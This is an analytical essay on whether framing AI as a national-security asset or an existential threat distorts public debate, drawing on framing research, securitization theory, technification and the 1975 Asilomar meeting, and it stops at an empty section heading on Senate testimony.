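# Whether framing AI as a national security tool or an existential threat distorts public debate

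## What the claim is and what would count as distortion

Artificial intelligence (AI) enters high-level political debate mainly in two forms. Governments present it as a source of national power that a country must secure before its rivals do. Some researchers, company heads and campaigners present it as a danger to humanity's survival. Critics say both presentations distort public debate by giving AI developers too much influence over policy and drawing attention away from harms that people already suffer. Defenders answer that AI really does affect the balance of power between states, or really could kill a great many people, and that saying so makes the public better informed.

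The dispute is hard to settle in that form because "distort" covers several complaints, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others. The argument also relies on the idea of a frame, which has a fairly exact meaning in communication research.

### What a frame is

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing in terms of selection and salience. To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, in a way that promotes a certain view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge those responsible and what to do about it. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news. Coverage using this frame presented foreign civil wars as problems caused by communist rebels, the rebels as atheistic aggressors, and American support for the other side as the solution. A text can frame an issue without including all four parts.

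Framing differs from lying because it can change people's choices without telling them anything false. An experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells, shows this. They asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. Program A would save 200 of them, while program B offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72 percent chose A. In a second experiment, another group saw the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under C, 400 people would die, and under D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose C, although it has the same result as A.

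Neither group had a fact that the other lacked, which separates framing from persuasion by new information. *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects* contrasts framing with traditional theories of persuasion, which concentrate on changes of belief. A frame instead changes which existing beliefs and values a listener draws on. Druckman (2001) gives the example of a Ku Klux Klan rally, which people judge differently as a question of free speech than as a question of public safety, even if they learn nothing new about the rally.

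Political frames seldom present the same information in different words, as the disease problem does. In *The Psychology of Framing*, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) reviewed the psychological research and concluded that framing effects are often a sensible response to messages that carry different information. The AI case fits this conclusion well, because the statement that AI could kill everyone both steers attention and makes a factual claim, which may be true. Someone may object to its emphasis or dispute its truth, and these objections need different evidence.

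Complaints about how people frame AI predate the current boom. In the summer of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 scholars, who said that the dominant stories presented AI as either a threat or a miracle cure and misled the public about the technology. Heads of government later took up the risk of extinction. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, convened an international summit in 2023. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper on the case for catastrophic risk, lists the summit among the signs of the idea's growing role in policy. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that such talk peaked in 2023 and 2024 and then gave way to talk of opportunity. Talk of the danger returned in force in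 September 2026, when Amodei and other industry leaders called for slower development.

### The two main frames and their rivals

The existential-risk frame presents AI as something that could kill humanity or permanently disempower it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in Hyams, 2026, *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*). That statement names only a problem, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, supplies all of Entman's parts. The problem is AI that people cannot control, and the causes are systems that speed up the building of their own successors and a commercial race to the bottom. Amodei judges building too fast to be "reckless," and the remedy is to slow down.

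The national-security frame presents AI as a source of state power or as a threat from rival states. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) warns that competitors are racing to exploit technologies that could reshape the global balance of power, and calls for the United States to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance."

The national security and existential threat frames compete with others. The present-harms frame focuses on effects people already feel, such as discrimination, job loss, surveillance and fraud. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) adds strained power grids, depleted water and the taking of other people's data. The economic frame presents AI as a source of growth. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of the visions behind AI policy, finds something close to this frame in Brazil, where policy treats AI as a precondition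 for progress and governance as a tool for raising national productivity. Official documents often mix frames. The Action Plan's opening lines, which Asia Times quotes, promise "broad economic and military benefits". Britain's AI Security Institute also combines concerns, working on catastrophic risks alongside misuse and bias.

Other researchers sort the material differently. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analyzed about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million Twitter posts, and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals. They found three main debates, one of which is about whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. They also cite an earlier scheme by Gilardi and colleagues with four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism (the view that faster development is better), immediate societal risks and balanced risks. That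 scheme has no separate narrative for national security. Any claim that one frame "dominates" therefore depends partly on the categories a researcher started with.

The existential-risk and national-security frames both make AI a matter of the highest stakes, but the first is about protecting humanity and the second is about protecting a particular state. Securitization theory, which studies how people come to accept an issue as a security threat, calls the thing to be protected the referent object. This difference often leads to opposite policies. Someone who fears for humanity has reason to want every country to slow down, including their own, while someone who fears for American primacy has reason to want a slowdown only in other countries. On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei's call, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation.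 Trump answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

One speaker may still use both frames. Amodei's essay also warns against leaving AI in the hands of authoritarian powers and argues that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. According to Semafor, Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. A study that classifies such a text under only one frame will attribute the text's effects to that frame, even though the other may have caused some of them.

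### Four claims in one

The charge that these frames distort public debate contains at least four claims: they draw attention away from other problems, give technologists too much voice, narrow the range of policies under discussion, and misstate the danger. Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, an accurate warning might still leave too much of the decision to technologists, and a warning might exaggerate the danger without drawing attention away from other problems.

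*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* argues that stories of catastrophe obscure the material conflicts that accompany the industry's expansion. Applied to existential risk, this argument is the distraction hypothesis. Framing theory lends it some support, since Entman points out that directing attention to one aspect of a subject directs it away from others. But Entman also cautions that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee that it influences readers, so a count of extinction headlines is weak evidence of distraction. Stronger evidence would be that people who had just read about extinction cared less about discrimination or fraud than similar people who had not, or that legislatures spent less time on those harms than they otherwise would have. If concern about present harms held steady, or rose along with concern about extinction, that would count against the hypothesis.

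A topic's share of AI coverage can mislead, because it can fall even when the amount of coverage doesn't. If coverage of extinction doubles and coverage of fraud stays the same, fraud's share falls. Both kinds of concern can also get a lot of attention at the same time. Superville and Tang's story on Trump's remarks, written at the height of the September warnings, also describes Americans in both parties raising alarms about farmland, water supplies and electricity bills near data centers. This is suggestive at most, because we can't know how much attention those concerns would have received without the warnings.

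**Voice.** Technologists here are the people who build AI or whom others treat as technical experts on it, whether or not they work for companies. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball describes the extinction story as "imposed by the AI industry itself," and in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, Ahmadzai (2026) argues that corporations are stirring up panic to invite rules that protect existing power structures rather than the public. But technologists could also distort the debate without meaning to. Anthis and colleagues cite 1994 research by Orlikowski and Gash, who found that technologists tend to judge a new tool by technical measures and apart from its social setting, while users see it as part of their daily routines. If that holds for AI, a debate led by technologists would miss much about how AI fits into people's lives.

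Evidence for the claim would show technologists taking a larger share of witness seats, quotations and advisory posts when officials treat a question as one of survival or security than when they treat the same question as one of, for example, consumer protection. It would also show policy moving toward what the technologists asked for, since they could be heard without getting their way. The frames would not be to blame if technologists were just as prominent under every frame, or if talk of security or survival brought in diplomats, soldiers and clergy who had previously stayed out.

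The defenders' usual reply only partly answers this criticism. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that AI experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried as those with ties, and cites a survey of conference researchers, most of them academics. That is good evidence against the idea that companies made the fear up, but it does little to answer the complaint about technologists, because academic AI researchers are technologists too.

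**Narrowed policies.** Entman's example is the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War. News coverage offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war now, or sanctions now and probably war later. Elites argued fiercely over those two. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside this frame, so journalists did not treat it as newsworthy, few people heard the case for it, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. A debate can look lively even when most of the options are missing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the same problem in AI policy, where the security framing turns choices with several legitimate answers into "binary questions of national survival." Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, worries that in Congress the word "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices.

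A researcher could test whether a frame narrows debate by listing the options in bills, hearings and news reports before and after the frame becomes common. The best evidence of narrowing would be an option that had backers and then disappeared without anyone having argued against it. An option that lost after a fair debate is not evidence of narrowing, because debates are meant to eliminate options. New options would count against the claim, and the existential-risk frame has produced some, including Amodei's proposal that outside evaluators work within AI companies with access like that of employees. The researcher would have to check the whole list, because a frame may add options at one end of the range and remove them at the other.

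One version of the distortion claim is that the frames misstate the danger. Against the existential-risk frame, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* holds that a high level of policy concern needs a correspondingly strong argument, and it disputes recent versions of one of the two main arguments, that AI agents would seek power. Against the national-security frame, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a single weapon, though they accept that the competition could include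 an arms race in military AI.

The second dispute is easier to check because researchers can compare Chinese spending, plans and official statements with what American speakers say about them. Nobody can observe how often AI causes human extinction, so researchers have to judge that risk indirectly, from the quality of the arguments, the behavior of current systems and the record of past forecasts. Speakers can understate a danger as well as overstate it. Trump's statement that those who warn about AI were "bringing up things that won't happen" is also a claim about the size of the danger, and it could be wrong.

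### The baseline problem

Calling a debate distorted implies a comparison with an undistorted one, and it is not obvious what that would look like. It would still contain frames, since Flusberg and colleagues regard framing as unavoidable because every message has to take one form and leave out others. Druckman quotes the political scientist John Zaller's remark that people discuss framing by elites "as if, in a healthy democratic polity, they would not occur." Entman describes the same problem in opinion polls. If an issue wins 40, 50 or 60 percent approval depending on which of three frames the pollster uses, asking which figure is the public's real opinion appears futile, because people would first have to agree on which frame was the most accurate, fair and complete.

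The debate as it stood before the frame arrived is a poor baseline, because it may already have been distorted. Suppose, with invented figures, that extinction takes up 10% of all AI coverage and a round of warnings raises this to 30%, reducing the share given to present harms. If the danger is real and deserves about 30%, the warnings have corrected a debate that had been neglecting it, but if it deserves only 2%, they have made an already skewed debate worse. The measured shift is the same in both cases. In Amodei's view, public alarm faded after 2024 while the world came "considerably closer to real danger." Anyone who accepts that view will think the debate was distorted when alarm was low.

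Attention could instead follow expected harm, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A one percent chance of killing eight billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, which would outweigh most other items on any government's agenda. A one-in-a-million chance comes to 8,000. Because the probability is disputed, judging whether attention is misplaced by this standard requires some view on whether the warnings are accurate. Entman suggests another standard for journalists, which is to make two or more interpretations of a problem equally salient. That works tolerably well when the interpretations have comparable support, but it misleads readers when one of them is badly mistaken.

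Judging whether technologists have too much influence on the debate requires a separate baseline, and the truth of their warnings matters less to it. If AI does threaten human survival and technologists saw this first, their knowledge would entitle them to a hearing on how likely the danger is and which safeguards work. But it would give them no special standing on how much risk a country should accept, who should bear the burden of caution or what the country should give up for speed. Amodei concedes this, writing that "society must have a say in how this technology is used."

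## How a subject comes to be treated as a security threat

People who call AI a matter of security or survival usually want governments to move faster, spend more or accept limits that legislators would otherwise refuse. Securitization theory describes how a subject comes to be seen as a threat that justifies such measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, part of a group known as the Copenhagen School, set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998).

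### From claim to emergency

A speaker, whom the theory calls the securitizing actor, claims that a danger threatens the survival of something valued, called the referent object. The speaker argues that the danger is too urgent for normal procedure and asks for measures that ordinary politics would not allow. An audience, such as a legislature or the voters, accepts or rejects the claim. Buzan and Wæver's definition, quoted in Stritzel (2007), describes a shared understanding within a political community "to treat something as an existential threat to a valued referent object."

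"Existential" has a wider meaning in this theory than in "existential risk." It covers threats to the survival of a single state, so speakers can securitize AI on behalf of a nation as well as humanity.

A speaker has made only a "securitizing move" until the audience agrees, according to the academic website E-International Relations. Agreement frees leaders to break normal procedures. The 1998 book, quoted in the website's *A Well-Intentioned Curse?*, describes securitization as the move that "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game."

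Counterterrorism went through the whole sequence, and the political theorist Rita Floyd uses it to show why the public is torn about exceptional security measures. In May 2013 two men murdered a British soldier, Lee Rigby, in London, and critics blamed the security services, which had known of both men for years. Two weeks later newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealing that American and British agencies had access to millions of emails and online chats. These revelations also caused an outcry. In *The Morality of Security*, Floyd thinks it is sensible for the public to distrust exceptional measures, even though it sometimes wants them, because they can take away people's rights, alienate whole groups and remove decisions from democratic control.

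A speaker can also persuade an audience that something is a security threat and change very little. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Floyd distinguishes rhetorical securitization, in which an audience at least tacitly accepts the claim, from full securitization, in which the speaker, or someone under the speaker's power, also starts to behave differently.

### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

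The 1998 scheme fits some cases badly, because officials may treat a subject as a security matter without naming an enemy or declaring an emergency. Later scholars therefore distinguished threats from risks. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) explains that a threat implies a direct causal chain that ends in harm, while a risk concerns the conditions that make a future harm possible. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) uses this distinction to sort American texts about AI and adds ordinary politics as a third category. The table summarizes the three categories, with an invented AI example for each.

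| | Threat-based securitization | Risk-based securitization | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speakers describe | Direct harm to the survival of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something governments can measure and adjust |
| Aim of the plan | Defense against an outside danger | Better governance and more resilience | The most benefit, after weighing other goods |
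| What it justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precautions and safety margins | Trade-offs |
| AI example | "A rival's AI will defeat us unless we act now" | "AI could make biological weapons easier to build" | "AI will raise output but cost some people their jobs" |

In ordinary politics, legislators can trade AI safety off against growth, privacy and cost. Threat-based securitization cuts that bargaining short. Critics complain that security talk narrows the range of policies under discussion, and this is the clearest way it could do so. Technification, which presents an issue as one that only technical experts can resolve, also cuts bargaining short.

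Risk-based framing looks milder, but it may never end, because nobody can defeat a risk the way an army defeats an enemy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that it can make insecurity seem permanent. Hobson and Corry think it can also spread further than anyone originally wanted. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis," in which guarding against every technology that might destroy civilization leads to surveillance of the entire planet.

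### Why humanity is hard to protect

In 2009 Buzan and Wæver used the term macrosecuritization for cases in which many smaller security concerns are organized around one worldwide danger. The referent object, meaning the thing to be protected, is then larger than a state and is usually humanity. No government represents humanity, so the existential-risk frame is harder to turn into policy than the national-security frame.

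Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, studied why states so often fail to take extraordinary action on humanity's behalf. The memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the abstract of Sears's dissertation. Sears argued that no world authority can speak and act for humanity, so the decision falls to the great powers. Within each power, two accounts compete, one about securing humanity and the other about securing the nation. If the first prevails, the powers can agree on a common response, but if the second does, each puts its own power and security first because fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the common danger. Sears thought the outcome depends on how stable the distribution of power is, on the power and interests of the domestic groups making each case, and on what political leaders believe about the threats.

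Accounts of AI centered on national security have an inherent advantage over those centered on humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Buzan and Wæver's view that states and civilizations remain referent objects (the things said to need protection) for longer than humanity does, perhaps because facing a clearly defined outsider strengthens their members' sense of a common identity.

One of Sears's three cases is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) covers the same history. Its author writes in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* that leading scientists and many politicians called for international control, and some even for world government, but President Harry Truman was only half persuaded and Joseph Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time people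 widely recognized the danger, societies had built arrangements around the bomb that made it hard to give up. The author thinks AI may follow the same path.

But the author also gives a reason for inaction that does not depend on rivalry. In any given year a nuclear war is improbable, so each generation of leaders can enjoy the benefits of deterrence and leave most of the risk to later ones. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, a study by Uchaev and Kvartalnov, argues that inaction occurs because officials who work within a system of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" dangers such as nuclear weapons and climate change, or regard them as compatible with humanity's indefinite existence. If either account is right, better relations between Washington and Beijing would not be enough to produce a common response to AI.

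Sears's evidence is thin for such a broad claim. The dissertation has three cases, and the third, AI since 2014, was still unfolding. In *Nathan Sears* (2023), a tribute by a colleague, Belfield doubts whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and launched the largest biological weapons program ever. He also suggests that limits on anti-ballistic missiles were an excellent example of great-power cooperation. Rivals can also reach narrow agreements on AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites the November 2024 agreement on AI and nuclear weapons between President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping.

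Even a successful macrosecuritization might not serve everyone. Hobson and Corry note that people who spoke for "humanity" in the past often left some humans out, and that populations today differ greatly in how much they contribute to extreme risks and how exposed they are to them. They fear that emergency measures could serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity."

### Threat and risk in American texts on AI

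Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined which of these logics American speakers use. They chose 25 texts from government bodies, from technical and scientific organizations and experts, and from the news outlets CNN and *The New York Times*. Each text had to come from an established channel and from someone with the authority or influence to shape public discussion. For the government group, they searched official websites for documents that explicitly connected AI with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "threat," "regulation" and "adversary," taking the first codes from securitization theory and adding others after a first reading. They used software to count how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

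"Security" was the most frequent of the listed codes, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Militarization" had 575, "regulation" 457 and "threat" 383. "Regulation" appeared together with "risk" 66 times but with "adversary" only once.

The paper mainly compares a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, with Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It cites the first document as the commission's 2019 interim report. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings in the report and 1.60% in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% in the report and 20.32% in the order. The report also refers to China 696 times. The paper therefore classifies the report as threat-based and the order as risk-based. It still counts the order as a kind of securitization, because the order treats AI as an exceptional problem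 and names dangers to national security.

The paper favors the explanation that institutions describe AI in terms of their own mandates. It also considers whether the president's politics matter, since most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. It leaves that question open, partly because one of Trump's orders, on the use of AI by federal agencies, leans toward the risk-based framing.

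The documents' subject matter would be a simpler explanation for much of the contrast. Congress and the president set up a national security commission to write about national security, so its report will mention armed forces and adversaries often, whatever its members think of exceptional measures. The study's most militarized government document, a Congressional Research Service report titled *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, supports this explanation. "Militarization" made up 43.7% of its codings, which may reflect the report's topic more than any alarm on its author's part.

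Scientists and technical experts mostly spoke about humanity rather than the nation. Three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, warn of catastrophic risk to humanity and call for international governance. The paper classes these statements as risk-based macrosecuritization. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, was an exception. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* presents the United States, as leader of the "free world," as under threat from China. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a July 2024 reply that draws on Sears, objects that the essay makes the dangerous world it depicts more likely by persuading readers that AI is a contest between nations. Two of the 25 texts, including a State Department statement from September 2024, contained no security language.

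The study examines what people said but cannot show whether their audience believed them, which in the theory decides whether a securitizing move succeeds. It also cannot show how common security language is in American debate about AI, because its search for government documents admitted only those that already dealt with security, risks or threats. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation*, a similar analysis of 44 influential documents from 2019 to 2025, found that presenting AI as an opportunity was one of three main patterns. The study's own sample is also small and ends in 2024, before Trump's second term, and its authors describe no check on whether a second reader would have coded the passages the same way. They work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the research, so they have a professional interest in such dangers, although they recommend handling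 AI through ordinary politics where possible.

Counting words also misses securitization that happens through practice. Davutoğlu's *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power* describes defense units trying out the most capable AI models, federal agencies seeking early access to them, and security officials consulting company executives. None of these steps requires a speech about survival, but together they can place a technology that civilians use every day under classified testing and executive control, with less room for the public to object.

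### The extinction statement of 2023

This scheme can be applied to the best-known warning about AI, a single sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The speakers are the center and those who signed the sentence, including AI researchers and the heads of leading AI companies. The alleged danger is extinction, and the referent object is humanity, which is implied but not named. The exceptional measures are harder to identify, because the speakers ask only for "priority" and mention no law, treaty or halt to development. They don't name an audience either, though "global" suggests governments everywhere.

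Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the sentence threat-based macrosecuritization because it mentions extinction, calls for urgent action and places AI beside nuclear war, which has historically justified exceptional forms of governance. The comparison with pandemics supports their reading, since Floyd cites governments' responses to Covid-19 as examples of full securitization. Yet by their own criteria the sentence could just as well be risk-based. It uses the words "mitigating" and "risk," identifies no adversary and contains no demand that would break the normal rules. The text is so short that the choice is largely up to the reader, and supporters of a ban and supporters of a research program could both sign it.

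Publishing the claim does not show that the audience accepted it. Hobson and Corry cite a *Guardian* report of May 25, 2023 that the British prime minister's office had acknowledged an "existential" risk from AI for the first time. The center published its sentence five days later, so the acknowledgment cannot have been a response to it. The sentence added to a process already under way, and nobody can determine its separate effect from the order of events.

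Full securitization would require measures outside normal politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not think Biden's order, which came five months later, needed such measures, because its reporting duties for AI developers resemble standard practice in the drug and aviation industries. They think a system requiring the government to register, monitor and control every AI model above a certain level of capability would probably require securitization first.

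### When national measures protect everyone

Sears's account makes national securitization seem to work against human survival. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think this depends on what a state fears. Suppose a government fears terrorists will use AI to develop biological weapons. It could require AI developers on its territory to limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten screening of orders for DNA sequences that could be used in a weapon. The government would be acting to protect its own country, but these measures would also make other countries safer.

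They make a similar argument about a measure aimed directly at a rival. The United States could order its leading AI companies to improve their cybersecurity so that China cannot copy model weights, the numbers that encode what a trained model has learned. This would also make the models harder for terrorists to obtain. National action is also easier to start, since a state can use agencies it already has, while a treaty needs negotiating partners. As a precedent, they cite states that dismantled their biological weapons programs for national security reasons and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. Belfield's point about Soviet cheating weakens this precedent, because one state's restraint did not make its main rival follow.

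In other cases, measures taken for national security would endanger everyone. A state that sees AI as a source of military advantage will probably militarize it, spend more on the AI race and take less care. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to speed up development of artificial general intelligence. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe an extreme case in which a country that expects a rival to gain an insurmountable lead might attack the rival's data centers first.

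They conclude that the choice of referent object (what is said to need protection) matters less than how speakers describe the threat and which measures follow. This usefully corrects a simple contrast between protecting the nation and protecting humanity, but all their examples except biological weapons are hypothetical. Safeguards in American models also protect other countries, but only until someone can obtain an equally capable model without them.

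### Securitization in China

Agreement between rivals also depends on how China's leaders present AI at home. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government treats AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Beijing seeks this audience's help more than its permission. Zeng traces the trend to long-standing anxiety about China's technological position, the regime's concern for its own security and tension with other great powers. The strategy could turn policy inward and damage the AI industry it is meant to promote.

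Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, finds that ChatGPT's success made Chinese officials fear both falling behind the United States and losing ideological control at home. Beijing responded with rules to keep domestic order and efforts to advance its own technology. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then caused alarm in the United States. International relations scholars call this pattern a security dilemma, in which steps that one side takes for its own safety make the other side feel less safe.

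In China, security language did not immediately bring central control. The national AI plan of 2017 invoked national security and competitiveness, but Bartley explains in *China's AI Development Trajectory* (2025) that local governments took it largely as an invitation to build their own industries. Beijing tightened coordination only after 2022, partly because of American export bans and disappointing results. China had aimed to be 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2025, but estimates for 2024 put the figure at 30%. In July 2025 Xi publicly criticized "reckless investment" by local governments in strategic industries.

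According to Forsyth, in *Book Review*, Zeng's later book argues that economic priorities drive Chinese AI policy more than security priorities do. An American speaker who quotes only the security passages of Chinese documents will therefore make the policy look more focused on security than it is.

### When securitization is justified

Securitization theory contains no test of whether a threat is real, and Wæver regards this as part of the design. In a passage that E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* quotes, he calls being a security matter "a quality, not of threats but of their handling." Classifying the extinction statement as a securitizing move therefore does not show whether AI could kill everyone. But critics can move too easily from finding that speakers constructed a threat to concluding that they exaggerated it. The criminologist Ian Loader, writing in a symposium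 on Floyd's book, sees the same problem in research on moral panics, where scholars tend to assume that a reaction is out of proportion without showing it.

Floyd answers the problem with a theory of just securitization, modeled on the tradition of just war. Emergency measures are permissible only if they pass five tests, which Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, summarizes:

1. An objective threat must endanger, with sufficiently high probability, the survival or essential character of a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or individual people.
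2. The thing under threat must deserve protection, which for a political order means meeting its people's basic needs and respecting those of outsiders.
3. The speaker must sincerely intend to protect it.
4. The expected good must exceed the expected harm.
5. The measures must have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

Further rules cover how officials carry out the measures, including respect for certain human rights, and require officials to end the measures once the threat is gone. Passing the five tests makes emergency measures permissible but does not oblige anyone to take them. In *When is securitization morally required?*, Floyd argues that a duty to take them arises only as a last resort.

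The tests show differences between the two AI frames that counting words would miss. Whether extinction meets the first test depends almost entirely on how probable it is. For national security, much depends on what the speaker says is in danger. A country can lose its lead in AI and keep its political order, so losing the lead would not meet the first test by itself, although a likely attack made possible by that loss might. The fifth test applies to both frames, so even someone who accepts that AI threatens human survival must still show that an emergency program would work better than ordinary regulation.

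Floyd's tests are so strict that, as Floyd admits, no real case may ever have passed them. Loader doubts that officials would apply them in an emergency, because people in that position often deny that they are doing anything exceptional. Loader is also surprised that the tests do not include the audience's consent. Floyd thinks the requirement to meet basic human needs serves the same purpose, but an emergency could in principle pass all five tests without the public's agreement.

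## Who gets heard when AI is treated as a matter of security or survival

When officials believe a danger is urgent and hard to understand, they tend to turn to technical experts, who may then end up deciding questions that have little to do with technology. *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) describes how this process, called technification, works in computer security. The complaint that technologists have too much say over AI largely follows the paper's argument, but it also depends on the claim that talk of security or survival gives technologists more influence than they would have had anyway.

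### From urgency to authority

In the 1990s American politicians, companies and journalists warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor," in which damage to computer networks would spread to finance, the armed forces and the rest of society. Cold war strategists could point to Hiroshima to show what nuclear war would mean, but no network failure on the scale of these warnings had ever happened. Nobody could check the warnings against experience or show that the disaster was impossible.

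The public and most politicians lacked the knowledge to judge the warnings. Methods of attack changed quickly, and companies and armed forces kept much of the evidence secret. Because the danger was described as so grave, leaving it to amateurs also seemed wrong. Computer scientists therefore gained the authority to speak about the unknown.

Their advice also looked neutral, because an engineer who recommends a safeguard seems only to be solving a problem. Hansen and Nissenbaum think this appearance can hide political choices, such as whom to treat as an enemy. A politician's open demand for emergency measures attracts attention and opposition, which a technical measure seldom does. For this reason, Hansen and Nissenbaum warn that moving an issue from security officials to experts does not return it to public debate.

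Their main case is Estonia. In the spring of 2007, after the government moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers brought down the websites of the president, the parliament and the two largest banks. Linnar Viik, a government IT consultant, said the attackers were trying to take the country "back to the cave, back to the Stone Age." Viik was a technical adviser, but he was answering the political question of whether the attackers threatened Estonia's independence, not the technical question of how they overwhelmed the websites.

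How far technification goes depends on how difficult the science is and how much audiences expect themselves to know. Hansen and Nissenbaum observe that people expect the public to know more about the environment than about computer security, and that repeated disputes over evidence have made some environmental experts look like political actors. AI resembles computer security in its speed, its trade secrets and its lack of a past catastrophe. But AI researchers also disagree in public about whether their work could kill everyone, so the public may come to see them more like environmental experts.

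### Asilomar

Critics of expert control often cite a 1975 meeting of biologists. Biologists had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer class about a plan to put genes from a tumor virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The course's teacher, Robert Pollack, feared that a cancer-causing gene could spread through the population and insisted that the experiment stop, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025). Mertz gave it up. Berg and other scientists later called for a pause on certain experiments, and in February 1975 some 150 people met at Asilomar, on the California coast, to work out how the research could continue. Most were American scientists, and 16 journalists also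 attended, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder*.

The meeting produced guidelines for using physical and biological barriers to keep dangerous organisms inside the laboratory. The organizers had left ethics and biosecurity off the agenda. According to *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, they also did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, because the scientists felt unable to assess those risks reliably. Genetically modified crops later set off long disputes over ecology, patents, farmers' livelihoods and food security, most of which the meeting had ignored.

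People were already raising these questions before Asilomar. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) retells a journalist's account of a 1971 summer school in Sicily, where about 80 people argued until midnight over whether scientists should do such experiments at all. Berg wanted to discuss health hazards instead but "couldn't get a word in edgewise." At Asilomar, health hazards were the agenda. Money was also at stake by then, since Stanford had filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974. Yi notes that Berg, one of Asilomar's organizers, already knew about the patent effort.

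The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* explains that defining the problem as technical justified letting scientists govern themselves, because only they could solve a technical problem. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

Others remember the meeting as a model of responsibility, and some scientists think it disrupted good research for no reason. The historian who planned the meeting's anniversary summit described all of these views in Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. The admirers have a point, because scientists voluntarily stopped work that could have advanced their careers, and containment was a sensible answer to the hazard they knew best.

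Asilomar supports only part of the critics' case about AI. It shows that experts who define a hazard can leave out what others care about, but the organizers did this while keeping security off the agenda. Some participants wanted an explicit ban on biological weapons, and Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against such weapons, was absent. The scientists gained their authority because the hazard looked technical, without appealing to national security. They gave up some of that authority when, under threat of legislation, they accepted a few representatives of the public on the federal committee that advised on the research, although *CRISPR Democracy* doubts that these members had much effect.

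### Who testified in the Senate

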